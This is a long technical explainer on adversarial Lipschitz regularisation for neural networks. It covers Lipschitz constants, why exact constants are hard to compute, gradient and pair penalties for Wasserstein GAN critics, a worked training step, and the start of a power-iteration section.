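# Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation: penalising the worst-case Lipschitz ratio of a neural network

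## What is a Lipschitz constant, and why hold it down in training?

Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation is a method for training neural networks so that a small change in input causes only a limited change in output. For each training input, the method searches for a nearby input that maximises the ratio of the change in output to the distance between the two inputs. It adds a penalty to the training objective when that ratio exceeds a chosen target. The ratio is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) proposed the method for a type of image generator, the Wasserstein generative adversarial network, and other researchers have since tried similar methods on classifiers.

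### Ratios and constants

For a function $f$ of one variable, the Lipschitz ratio of two different inputs $x$ and $y$ is the distance between their outputs divided by the distance between the inputs, $|f(x)-f(y)|/|x-y|$. This is the steepness of the straight line through the two points on the graph of $f$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the largest ratio over all pairs (strictly, the smallest number that no ratio exceeds), and a function whose constant is at most $K$ is called "$K$-Lipschitz".

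For $f(x)=3x+2$, every pair has ratio 3, so the constant is 3. For $f(x)=x^2$, the ratio is $|x+y|$, which grows without limit, so the function has no finite constant on the whole line. Near any given point, though, the ratio is bounded. If $x=1$ and $y$ stays within 0.5 of it, the largest ratio is 2.5, at $y=1.5$. With a radius of 0.1 it is 2.1, and as the radius shrinks to zero it approaches 2, the derivative of $x^2$ at 1. A constant with one point fixed and the other kept within a given radius is called local, while the constant over all pairs is called global. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, instead call a constant local when both points range freely over a limited region.

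A neural network has many inputs and many outputs. A classifier of small handwritten digits might take in 784 pixel values and give out ten scores, one per digit. The definition carries over once a norm, meaning a measure of a vector's length, replaces the absolute value:

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

Here $\sup$ stands for the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. The norm is the ordinary Euclidean length unless stated otherwise.

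Global and local constants can differ noticeably even in a tiny network. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) reports a global constant of 4.23 for a network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 units, and a local constant of 3.32 when every input is between −0.1 and 0.1. Some architectures have no finite global constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that the sensitivity of self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind large language models, grows with the size of the input, so only local constants make sense for it.

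### Small displacements and the Jacobian

Searching over all pairs is awkward, and calculus offers a shortcut. Write the second point as $x+r$, where $r$ is a short displacement. If $f$ is differentiable at $x$, then

$$f(x+r)\approx f(x)+J(x)\,r,$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Subtract $f(x)$, take lengths, divide by $\|r\|$, and the Lipschitz ratio becomes approximately $\|J(x)r\|/\|r\|$. The length of $r$ cancels out of this expression, leaving only its direction. The largest value over all directions is the spectral norm of $J(x)$, its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. As the radius shrinks, then, the local constant at $x$ tends to the spectral norm of the Jacobian there. For a network with a single output the Jacobian is just the gradient written as a row, and its spectral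 norm is the gradient's length.

The global constant is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian takes anywhere. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state this as a consequence of a theorem of Rademacher. Intuitively, each short step along the straight line from $x$ to $y$ changes the output by at most the step's length times the largest spectral norm on the line, so the total change is at most the distance from $x$ to $y$ times that norm.

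Most networks are not differentiable everywhere, because they are usually built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero. Jordan and Dimakis handled such kinks by allowing, at each one, every average of the Jacobians found just beside it. They also point out that standard software can compute the wrong slope at a kink. For example, the function $2x-\operatorname{relu}(x)+\operatorname{relu}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the software takes the derivative of the ReLU at zero to be zero and therefore gives a slope of 2 there. Jordan and Dimakis proved that almost no choice of weights leads to such errors, so in practice the gradients that software computes are safe to use.

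### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are active. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest spectral norm among the linear maps for these regions. The number of regions is finite, but so large that the constant is hard to compute.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study a very simple network, $f(x)=\sum_i \operatorname{relu}(a_i\cdot x)$, which has one hidden layer, no biases, and every output weight equal to one. The gradient at $x$ is the sum of the weight vectors $a_i$ whose units are on, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ vectors can produce. They proved that computing this constant is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it for every such network in time polynomial in the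 network's size unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Scaman and Virmaux had already shown this in 2018 for general two-layer ReLU networks. If the number of inputs is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs, so this doesn't help with images, which have many.

Approximating the constant is also hard in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) argues this for three-layer networks by constructing a network whose constant is zero or non-zero depending on the answer to a known NP-hard problem. An algorithm that estimates the constant within any factor must distinguish zero from non-zero, so it would also solve the NP-hard problem. Depth alone can make approximation hard. According to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic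 Programs* (2026), even for a deep network with one input number, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP, because each extra fold in such a network can double the number of linear pieces.

These theorems concern the worst case, and exact methods do work on small networks, but they quickly become too slow as networks grow. Splittgerber's algorithm splits input space into ever smaller regions and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. It took 37 seconds on a ReLU network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 12 units each. With 24 units in each hidden layer, it had not finished after 12 hours.

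### The product of the layers

The usual substitute is an upper bound that takes almost no time to compute. If one function stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, applying both in succession stretches them by at most $L_1L_2$. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and the ReLU's constant is 1. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

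It can be far too large, as the absolute value function shows. A network with two hidden units computes it exactly:

$$|x|=\operatorname{relu}(x)+\operatorname{relu}(-x).$$

The first layer maps $x$ to the pair $(x,-x)$, whose length is $\sqrt2\,|x|$, so its spectral norm is $\sqrt2$. The last layer adds two numbers. It maps the vector $(1,1)$, of length $\sqrt2$, to 2, so its spectral norm is also $\sqrt2$. The product is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the slope of $|x|$ is never steeper than 1. The product is too large because the ReLU always sets one of the two hidden values to zero. This undoes the stretching of the first layer and prevents the hidden vector from pointing along $(1,1)$, the direction that the last layer stretches most.

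Choosing different weights would not close the gap between the layer product and the true constant. The example comes from *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018), which measures length by the largest coordinate instead of the Euclidean norm (the product is again 2) and proves that no ReLU network computes $|x|$ with a layer product below 2. The function $\sin x$ also has constant 1, but approximating it ever more closely over the whole line requires a layer product that grows without limit. For the Euclidean norm, *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that ReLU networks whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent $|x|$. When Splittgerber trained 20 small ReLU networks on data from $|x|$ without constraints, their mean true constant was 1.15, close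 to the correct value of 1, but their mean layer product was 3.12.

The slack grows with depth, because the product is tight only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most, and in practice these directions rarely line up. Scaman and Virmaux measured this effect on networks with two inputs, few enough for a fine grid search to come close to the true constant.

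| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Largest value found by grid search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product came to 36 million. Nobody knows the network's true Lipschitz constant, though Scaman and Virmaux think it is probably well below that.

### Two reasons to want a small constant

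One reason to hold down a classifier's Lipschitz constant is to make it more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person may see no difference, yet enough to change the network's answer. Let $g$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of some rival, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $g$. A displacement $r$ lowers $g$ by at most $L\|r\|$, so the rival cannot overtake while $\|r\|$ is smaller than $g(x)/L$. If the correct class leads by 2 and $L$ is 4, no alteration shorter than 0.5 will flip the answer to that rival. An upper bound on $L$ that is a thousand times too large makes the guaranteed distance a thousand times smaller.

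In principle, a classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant and still be accurate, though the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) records the criticism that this constraint can stop a network from doing its job. Huster and colleagues showed that if points with different labels always lie more than a distance $c$ apart, some function with constant $2/c$ classifies all of them correctly and tolerates any alteration shorter than $c/2$. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 95 per cent of the images lie at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another digit, which would allow alterations of about 2. However, the function in their proof looks up the nearest training example, and they expect it to do badly on new data. The result therefore doesn't show whether training can find a smooth classifier that generalises.

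The second reason comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network consists of two networks: a generator turns random noise into samples, and an opponent learns to tell those samples from real ones. In the Wasserstein version the opponent is a critic, which gives each sample a score, and the scores serve to estimate how far the generated distribution lies from the real one. The measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Computing it directly means finding the best way to pair up the two distributions. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula replaces that search with a search over functions:

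$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big).$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of real samples, $Q$ is the distribution of generated samples, and $f$ is a critic, a function that gives each sample a single number as its score. $\mathbb{E}_P[f]$ and $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$ are the average scores over samples drawn from $P$ and $Q$. The supremum is over all functions whose Lipschitz constant, $\operatorname{Lip}(f)$, is at most 1. The distance is therefore the largest difference in average score between the two distributions that any 1-Lipschitz critic can achieve.

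Suppose all the real data are at 3 and all the generated data are at 0. A 1-Lipschitz critic can make the two scores differ by at most 3, and $f(x)=x$ achieves this, so the formula gives the correct distance, 3. If the critic is allowed a constant of 10, the formula gives 30. With no limit on the constant, the critic can increase the difference indefinitely by steepening its slope, so its scores no longer measure the distance.

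The Wasserstein distance is worth the extra effort because it shrinks steadily as the generated point moves from 0 towards 3. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original generative adversarial networks approximate, stays at its maximum until the point reaches 3. Terjék uses the Wasserstein version for this reason, since the original networks can leave the generator with unstable gradients or none when the two distributions do not overlap.

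### Everywhere, or near the data

Two families of methods hold the constant down, and the first does so by constraining the weights. The first Wasserstein networks clipped every weight to a fixed range, and spectral normalisation later divided each layer's matrix by its spectral norm. Such a constraint holds everywhere in input space, even at inputs the network will never receive, but it limits the product of the layers' constants, which can be larger than the network's true constant. This looseness is a problem for a critic. Anil and colleagues note that the best critic has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, and prove that a ReLU network with layer norms of at most 1 can have such a gradient only if it is a linear function.

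The other family of methods leaves the weights unconstrained and penalises the network where it is found to be steep. Gradient penalties use the gradient at sampled points. Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation instead measures ratios on pairs of inputs, as does *CLIP*, a closely related method by Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021). With a target of 1, a pair penalty is zero for the two-unit network for $|x|$, since none of its ratios exceeds 1. Capping the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants at 1 would exclude that network.

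The penalty does not guarantee that the network is $K$-Lipschitz everywhere. Terjék claims only that the trained network is approximately $K$-Lipschitz "around the sample points", and the slope can still rise far from the data. Near the data, the effect depends on finding pairs of inputs with a high Lipschitz ratio, and picking points at random is a poor way to find them. On a small network that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, Jordan and Dimakis found that the largest gradient norm among randomly selected points was 42 per cent below the exact Lipschitz constant.

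## Which pairs of inputs does the penalty look at, and what does it charge for them?

Before Terjék's paper, several groups had tried to limit a critic's slope with penalties. Penalising the gradient at single points worked. Penalising pairs of points follows the definition of the Lipschitz constant more literally, but it failed on photographs when used alone, seemingly because of how the pairs were chosen.

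### Penalties on the gradient

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (GAN is short for generative adversarial network), introduced the gradient penalty as a replacement for weight clipping. Their clipped critics learned functions that were much too simple, and in 12-layer networks the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. The new method leaves the weights free and adds a term to the critic's training loss:

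$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1\big)^2.$$

Here $\nabla f(\hat x)$ is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to its input, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" uses $\lambda = 10$ in all its experiments. Each $\hat x$ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. The penalty is two-sided, so it is the same for a gradient norm of 0.5 as for one of 1.5.

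Gulrajani and colleagues penalise slopes below 1 as well as above it, although a Lipschitz constraint only requires the slope to be at most 1. They do this because they proved a result about the best pairing of real and generated samples, which defines the Wasserstein distance. On the line between two paired samples, the best critic has a gradient of length exactly 1 wherever it is differentiable. The best pairing is unknown during training, so they drew the real and the generated sample independently.

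Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, raised two objections. Samples drawn independently are usually not partners in the best pairing, so the theorem does not cover the lines between them. The best critic can also have kinks. Suppose the real data are all at 0, and half the generated data are at −1 and half at 1. The best critic is then $1-|x|$, which has a sharp peak at 0. Any smooth approximation must level off at the peak, and the two-sided penalty charges it for that. Petzka and colleagues therefore proposed a one-sided penalty, which charges only gradient norms above 1:

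$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big(\max\{0,\ \|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1\}\big)^2.$$

Gulrajani and colleagues had also tried the one-sided penalty. When they trained randomly chosen architectures with each penalty, the two-sided one did better 100 times and the one-sided one 77 times, a difference that is not statistically significant. Petzka and colleagues instead varied $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs, and measured the Inception Score, which is high when a pretrained classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary from image to image.

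| Weight λ | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The gap at $\lambda=5$ is within the reported variation, but the one-sided penalty does better in every row. Petzka and colleagues also recorded how much of the two-sided penalty came from gradient norms below 1. At $\lambda=5$, where training went well, that part had almost vanished, so the two-sided penalty was effectively one-sided.

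The gradient norm limits the slope in every direction, but only at the point where it is computed. Wei, Gong and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that the critic can therefore be arbitrarily steep around the real data early in training. The generated samples are still far from the real ones at that stage, so most points on the lines between them are far from the real data too.

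### Penalties on sampled pairs

Petzka and colleagues also tested the most direct form of the constraint. They drew a real sample $x$ and a generated sample $y$ and charged for the Lipschitz ratio of that pair:

$$\Big(\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{\|x-y\|}-1\Big\}\Big)^2.$$

On two-dimensional toy data, training with this penalty converged. On CIFAR-10, with a penalty weight of either 5 or 100, the Inception Score rose at first but soon began to diverge. A variant that penalised the amount by which the score difference exceeded the distance, without dividing by the distance, was even less stable.

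Adler and Lunz (2018), in *Banach Wasserstein GAN*, offered an explanation. For two points close together, the ratio restricts the critic's slope only along the line joining them, so the critic can be steep in any other direction. Once the generator is fairly good, the real and generated samples lie near the same surface, and a line between two of them tends to run along it. For example, if the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and the critic is $f(x_1,x_2)=5x_2$, every pair of data points has ratio 0, even though the critic has slope 5 in the vertical direction. Adler and Lunz also expected a pair penalty to vary much more from sample to sample than a gradient penalty, but they argued this without testing it.

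Distant pairs have another weakness, because their ratio averages the slope over the whole distance between the two points. If the critic's output rises by 3 over the first unit of the line between them and stays constant for the next nine, the ratio is 0.3, even though the slope reached 3.

Wei and colleagues tried to get useful pairs by perturbing real images. They first penalised the ratio when it exceeded a target, as Petzka and colleagues had done, and made each pair by adding two separate samples of Gaussian noise to one image. The generator's images were blurred. When they randomly blanked input pixels instead, the generated handwritten digits had pieces missing. They succeeded with dropout inside the critic, which randomly switches off some of its hidden units. They ran the same image through the critic twice, with different units off, and treated the two scores as those of two "virtual"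 images close to the original.

The distance between two virtual images cannot be computed, so Wei and colleagues assumed that it was bounded, absorbed the bound into the target and set the target to 0. Their final term penalises any difference between the two passes and no longer contains a Lipschitz ratio. They also kept the gradient penalty. In a test with a small network and only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gradient penalty alone reached an Inception Score of 2.98, adding dropout raised this to 4.29, and adding the new term raised it to 5.13, so dropout alone accounted for more than half of the improvement.

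### Why random directions hide a steep slope

In July 2019 Terjék hypothesised that these failures occur because the ratio at a randomly chosen pair is far below the largest possible ratio, so the penalty is usually zero. A short calculation shows how large this gap can be when the second point of a pair is a random perturbation of the first.

A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ input values. Take a linear critic $f(x)=w\cdot x$ whose gradient $w$ has length 5, which is about the gradient norm that Terjék measured in a trained critic. For a displacement in the direction of a unit vector $u$, the Lipschitz ratio is $|w\cdot u|$, whatever the length of the displacement. Rotate the axes so that $w$ lies along the first one, and the ratio becomes $5|u_1|$. The squares of the 3,072 coordinates of $u$ add up to 1, so in a random direction each square is $1/3072$ on average. The typical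 ratio is therefore

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.09.$$

The direction of $w$ itself gives 5.

With a target of $K=1$, the penalty applies to a random displacement only if $|u_1|$ exceeds 0.2, about 11 times its typical size. Fewer than one random direction in $10^{26}$ meets this condition. In a batch of 64 random pairs, the largest ratio would typically be about 0.22. The gradient norm would have to reach roughly 23 before a typical batch contained a pair with a ratio above 1.

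Lowering the target to compensate works poorly because the ratio varies widely from one direction to the next. A critic with the correct gradient norm of 1 has a typical ratio of 0.018 in random directions. With $K=0.018$, the penalty would still penalise this critic on about 32 per cent of pairs, and it would be zero for the critic with norm 5 on about 16 per cent of them. Adler and Lunz expected this high variance.

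The calculation does not apply directly to the pairs used by Petzka and colleagues, because the line from a generated image to a real one is not a random direction. The critic is trained to score the two ends differently. The weaknesses of these pairs are instead that the ratio averages the critic's slope over a long distance and that the line between the two images runs along the data.

### The worst perturbation and its price

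Terjék kept the charge on pairs but replaced the random choice of partner with a search. For an input $x$, the worst perturbation is the displacement with the largest Lipschitz ratio:

$$r_{\text{adv}}=\underset{r\neq 0}{\arg\max}\ \frac{d_Y\big(f(x),\,f(x+r)\big)}{d_X\big(x,\,x+r\big)}.$$

Here $d_X$ measures the distance between two inputs and $d_Y$ the distance between two outputs, and $x+r$ must itself be a valid input. "Arg max" means the displacement at which the ratio is largest, as opposed to the ratio itself. The adversarial Lipschitz penalty is the excess of that largest ratio over the target constant $K$:

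$$L_{\text{ALP}}=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{d_Y\big(f(x),\,f(x+r_{\text{adv}})\big)}{d_X\big(x,\,x+r_{\text{adv}}\big)}-K\Big\}.$$

When $K$ is 1, the penalty is 4 if the worst pair has a ratio of 5, and zero if the worst ratio is 0.8. For a critic, $d_X$ is the Euclidean distance between two images, $d_Y$ is the absolute difference between their scores, and $K=1$. Terjék applies the penalty at the real and generated samples instead of at points on the lines between them.

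The method only approximates the worst perturbation. It sets $r=\varepsilon u$, where $u$ is a unit direction found by power iteration and $\varepsilon$ is a length drawn at random from a distribution the user chooses.

*A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2020) lists the method as a variant of the gradient penalty. This is accurate for very short displacements, because the largest ratio is then effectively the gradient norm, and the penalty before any squaring is the same as a one-sided gradient penalty at $x$.

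At longer distances, the pair penalty and the gradient penalty can differ. Suppose that along the steepest direction the critic's slope is 0.2 for the first half unit and 4 for the next half unit. The gradient norm at $x$ is 0.2, so a one-sided gradient penalty is zero there. A displacement of length 1 changes the score by $0.1+2=2.1$, so the pair penalty is 1.1. A long displacement can also miss a steep slope near $x$. If the slope is 4 for the first tenth of a unit and zero afterwards, a displacement of length 1 has a ratio of only 0.4, while one of length 0.1 has a ratio of 4. No single length detects the steep section in both cases, so Terjék draws $\varepsilon$ at random to apply the penalty at different scales.

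### Plain, squared or summed

The training loss can include the excess, its square, or their sum, multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. A one-dimensional example shows how these choices differ. As in the earlier example, the real data is at 3 and the generated data is at 0. The critic is $f(x)=sx$, with slope $s$. Without a penalty, the critic's loss is the generated score minus the real score, or $-3s$, which has no minimum. The correct slope is 1, and the table gives the slope that minimises the total loss.

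| Charge for a slope above 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: $\lambda(s-1)$ | no limit | no limit | 1 |
| Squared: $\lambda(s-1)^2$ | 16 | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| Sum of both | 15.5 | 2 | 1 |

Under the plain penalty, each extra unit of slope above 1 brings a gain of 3 and a penalty of $\lambda$. The slope therefore stops at exactly 1 if $\lambda$ is above 3, and grows without limit if $\lambda$ is below 3. The squared penalty always stops the growth because it rises faster and faster, but the slope settles at $1+3/(2\lambda)$ rather than 1, because the penalty on small violations is too small to outweigh the gain. The sum of the two penalties also always stops the growth, and does so at exactly 1 once $\lambda$ reaches 3.

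Terjék chose between these forms by experiment and left open the question of how to choose on principle. The squared form worked best for the CIFAR-10 critic. Terjék also trained a Progressive GAN, which learns to generate small images first and then increases the resolution in stages. The squared form was stable there until the last stage, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where only the sum worked. For a classifier trained on few labels, the plain form worked best.

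The penalty also depends on whether the excesses are squared before or after averaging. Terjék's text describes the square of the average excess over a minibatch, the small group of samples used in one training step, but the formula for the CIFAR-10 critic averages the squares. If one sample has an excess of 4 and another has none, the average of the squares is 8 and the square of the average is 4. Averaging the squares gives more weight to the steepest pairs, whereas squaring the average gives every violating pair the same weight.

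A two-sided version also penalises ratios below 1. Terjék considered it better justified here than in the original gradient penalty. At a real or generated sample, the gradient of the best critic points along the line to the sample's partner in the best pairing, and the slope along that line should be exactly 1. A search for the steepest direction can therefore find the right line without knowing the pairing. In Terjék's test, the two-sided version performed about as well as the one-sided one at $\lambda=10$ but was less stable at other values of $\lambda$.

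All these penalties are soft, so the critic no longer solves exactly the problem that defines the Wasserstein distance. Terjék's later paper, *Moreau-Yosida f-divergences* (2021), treats this softening as a choice of what to measure. It replaces certain measures of the difference between distributions with approximations controlled by two parameters. One setting gives a hard Lipschitz constraint on the critic and others give only a penalty term, but the best critics have bounded Lipschitz constants in every case.

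### One training step

The following pseudocode performs one update of the critic, using the squared one-sided form.

```
x_real  = minibatch of real images
x_gen   = minibatch of images from the generator
x       = x_real and x_gen together

u       = steepest direction at each x, from power iteration
eps     = a random length for each x
r       = eps * u                        (held constant)

ratio   = |f(x) - f(x + r)| / eps
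excess  = max(0, ratio - K)

loss    = mean f(x_gen) - mean f(x_real) + lambda * mean(excess^2)
change the critic's weights to reduce the loss
```

As a numerical example, the critic $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with $w=(3,4)$ has two inputs and a gradient norm of 5. One real sample at $(1,1)$ has score 7, and one generated sample at $(0,0)$ has score 0. The settings are $K=1$, $\lambda=10$, and $\varepsilon=0.5$ for both samples.

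The score rises fastest in the direction of $w$, so $u=(0.6,0.8)$ and $r=(0.3,0.4)$. At the real sample, the score rises from 7 to $3\times1.3+4\times1.4=9.5$. The ratio is $2.5/0.5=5$ and the excess is 4. The generated sample gives the same ratio because the critic is linear. The loss is $0-7+10\times16=153$.

In the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$, the score terms contribute $(0,0)-(1,1)=(-1,-1)$ and the penalty contributes $\lambda\times2\times4\times u=80\,(0.6,0.8)=(48,64)$, for a total of $(47,63)$. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.01 changes $w$ to $(2.53,3.37)$. This reduces the gradient norm from 5 to 4.21 and the loss from 153 to about 97. After many such steps, the gradient norm settles at 1.07, and $w$ points from the generated sample towards the real one. The critic then estimates the distance between them as 1.51, compared with a true distance of 1.41.

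If the direction had been $(0.8,-0.6)$, at right angles to $w$, the ratio would have been 0, so the penalty would have contributed nothing and the score terms would have made the critic steeper.

After several critic updates (five in Terjék's CIFAR-10 experiment), the generator takes one step to raise the critic's scores for its images. The loss for that step doesn't include the penalty.

### What carries gradients

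This update differentiates both $f(x)$ and $f(x+r)$ with respect to the weights, which Terjék found best for critics. For the classifier with few labels, it was important to hold $f(x)$ constant, so that the network's current prediction at $x$ acts as a target for its prediction at $x+r$.

The difference probably arises because only the gaps between a critic's scores matter. With a constant $b$ added, the critic above becomes $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. If the derivative passes through both scores, $b$ cancels and the penalty doesn't change it. If $f(x)$ is held fixed, the penalty also moves $b$ up or down, depending on the direction of $r$, which adds noise without making the critic less steep.

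The displacement $r$ also depends on the weights, because changing the critic changes its steepest direction, but the pseudocode treats $r$ as a constant. This is consistent with Terjék's estimate that the search takes one backward pass per step, since differentiating through the search would require second derivatives.

The justification is the envelope theorem. Write $\theta$ for the critic's weights, $R(\theta,r)$ for the Lipschitz ratio between $x$ and $x+r$, and $r^*(\theta)$ for the displacement that maximises it. By the chain rule,

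$$\frac{d}{d\theta}R\big(\theta,r^*(\theta)\big)=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial r}\,\frac{dr^*}{d\theta}.$$

At an interior maximum, a small change in $r$ leaves the ratio unchanged to first order, so $\partial R/\partial r=0$ and the second term vanishes. If the maximum instead lies at the edge of an allowed radius, a longer $r$ would increase the ratio, but $r^*$ can only move along the edge. The ratio is flat to first order along the edge, so the second term is still zero. We can check this with the linear critic, whose largest ratio is $\|w\|$. The derivative of $\|w\|$ is $w/\|w\|=(0.6,0.8)$, and differentiating $w\cdot u$ with $u$ held fixed gives the same vector.

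The argument fails when $r$ is not a true maximiser, as is usual with an approximate search, because the second term is then generally not zero. The shortened derivative is still correct for the ratio at that pair, so a small step reduces that ratio, but the largest ratio may hardly change. If the search always returned $(1,0)$ for the critic $w=(3,4)$, the penalty could bring the first weight down to 1 but would never change the second, so the gradient norm would remain above 4.

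Ties between directions cause a milder problem. For a network with two outputs, $5x_1$ and $5x_2$, every direction has a ratio of 5. A step that reduces the ratio in one direction leaves it at 5 in another, so a later step has to reduce it there.

Sometimes no displacement maximises the ratio. For $f(x)=\sin x$ at $x=0$, the ratio $|\sin r|/|r|$ approaches 1 as $r$ shrinks but never reaches it. Terjék's definition assumes that some displacement reaches the maximum. Requiring displacements to have a minimum length avoids this problem and changes the result little here, since the ratio at $r=0.1$ is already 0.998.

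### Cost compared with a gradient penalty

A gradient penalty needs two rounds of differentiation. The first computes the gradient of the score with respect to the input. The second computes how the norm of that gradient changes with the weights, which requires second derivatives. Adler and Lunz note that computing the input gradient is an operation twice as deep as evaluating the critic, and training then has to differentiate through all of it. The calculation also includes the second derivatives of the activation functions, and Gulrajani and colleagues could not train critics that used the exponential linear unit, whose first derivative is continuous but not smooth. Replacing it with a very similar smooth function solved the problem. ReLUs caused no trouble, even though their derivative jumps at zero.

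The pair penalty uses only first derivatives. Each step of the search evaluates the critic at a displaced input and runs one backward pass to get the gradient with respect to that input. The penalty then requires one more evaluation, at $x+r$, and an ordinary backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the weights. The score $f(x)$ is already available from the main loss.

Even so, Terjék did not expect the method to be faster than a gradient penalty, and estimated that the running time is similar with one search step. Further steps add to it. Running time also depends on the number of points penalised. Terjék applied the penalty to both the real and the generated minibatch when training the CIFAR-10 critic, whereas Gulrajani and colleagues used one interpolated point for each pair of samples. Spectral normalisation takes much less computation than any of these penalties.

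### Tuning by counting violations

The user must choose $K$, $\lambda$, the distribution of $\varepsilon$ and the number of search steps, whereas a gradient penalty requires only $\lambda$ and the choice of points. To guide these choices, Terjék counts the samples in each minibatch whose pair has a ratio above $K$, and aims to keep this count away from both zero and the minibatch size.

If nearly every sample violates the target, either $K$ or the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too small and should be increased. If almost none do, $\lambda$ may be too large, in which case it should be reduced, or the search may be missing violations, which calls for a smaller $K$, different lengths or more search steps.

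For a critic, theory suggests $K=1$, though another value would only rescale the estimated distance. For labelled data, Terjék suggests the Lipschitz constant of the dataset, which is the largest ratio of label distance to input distance over all pairs of examples. If two images with different labels are 4 apart and their labels are $\sqrt2$ apart, any network that reproduces both labels exactly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.35. With a smaller $K$, the penalty would conflict with fitting the training labels. In the experiment with few labels, Terjék set $K=0$, which penalises every change in output.

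Adler and Lunz derived a rule of thumb for $\lambda$ for a gradient penalty. They considered a generator that outputs only blank images and a critic of the form $c\|x\|$, and found that the slope under the squared penalty is $c=1+m/(2\lambda)$, where $m$ is the average length of a real image. They recommend setting $\lambda$ to about $m$, which is 27 for CIFAR-10. Terjék found that 100 worked best for the pair penalty. Training was stable at 10 and 1,000 but gave worse results, and it diverged at 0.1, where the formula gives a slope of 136. The formula is not enough to predict which $\lambda$ will work, however, because the one-sided gradient penalty of Petzka and colleagues scored best at 0.1. The formula assumes a generator that has learned nothing, and the pull towards a steeper critic weakens as the generated images approach the real ones.

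The best range for $\varepsilon$ depended heavily on the task. Terjék drew it uniformly from 0.1 to 10 for CIFAR-10, from 0.1 to 100 for the images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ for a toy problem with two input values. The ranges differ partly because a perturbation of a given length changes each value less when it is spread over more of them. For example, a Euclidean length of 10 spread evenly over CIFAR-10's 3,072 values changes each by only 0.18, which is visible but modest because the pixel values here run from −1 to 1.

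A low violation count is the hardest to interpret, because either a well-behaved critic or a failed search can produce it. The critic's gradient norm at the same samples can reveal a failed search. If the norm is well above $K$ while the count stays near zero, either the search is returning poor directions or the displacements are so long that the ratio averages the steep part with flatter parts.

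## How does power iteration find the worst perturbation?

The search has to find one direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions for every CIFAR-10 image at every training step, so it must take little compute. Terjék took the solution from virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. That method penalises the largest change in a classifier's predicted class probabilities under a small perturbation, without needing labels. Terjék kept their derivation and replaced the divergence between class probabilities with a distance between outputs. The derivation needs a function that is smooth at $r=0$, and the critic's output distance is not, but the formula is still right for a slightly different reason.

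### From the distance to its Hessian

For a fixed input $x$, let $d(r)$ be the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(x+r)$. Among displacements $r$ of the same length, the one with the largest $d(r)$ also has the largest Lipschitz ratio.

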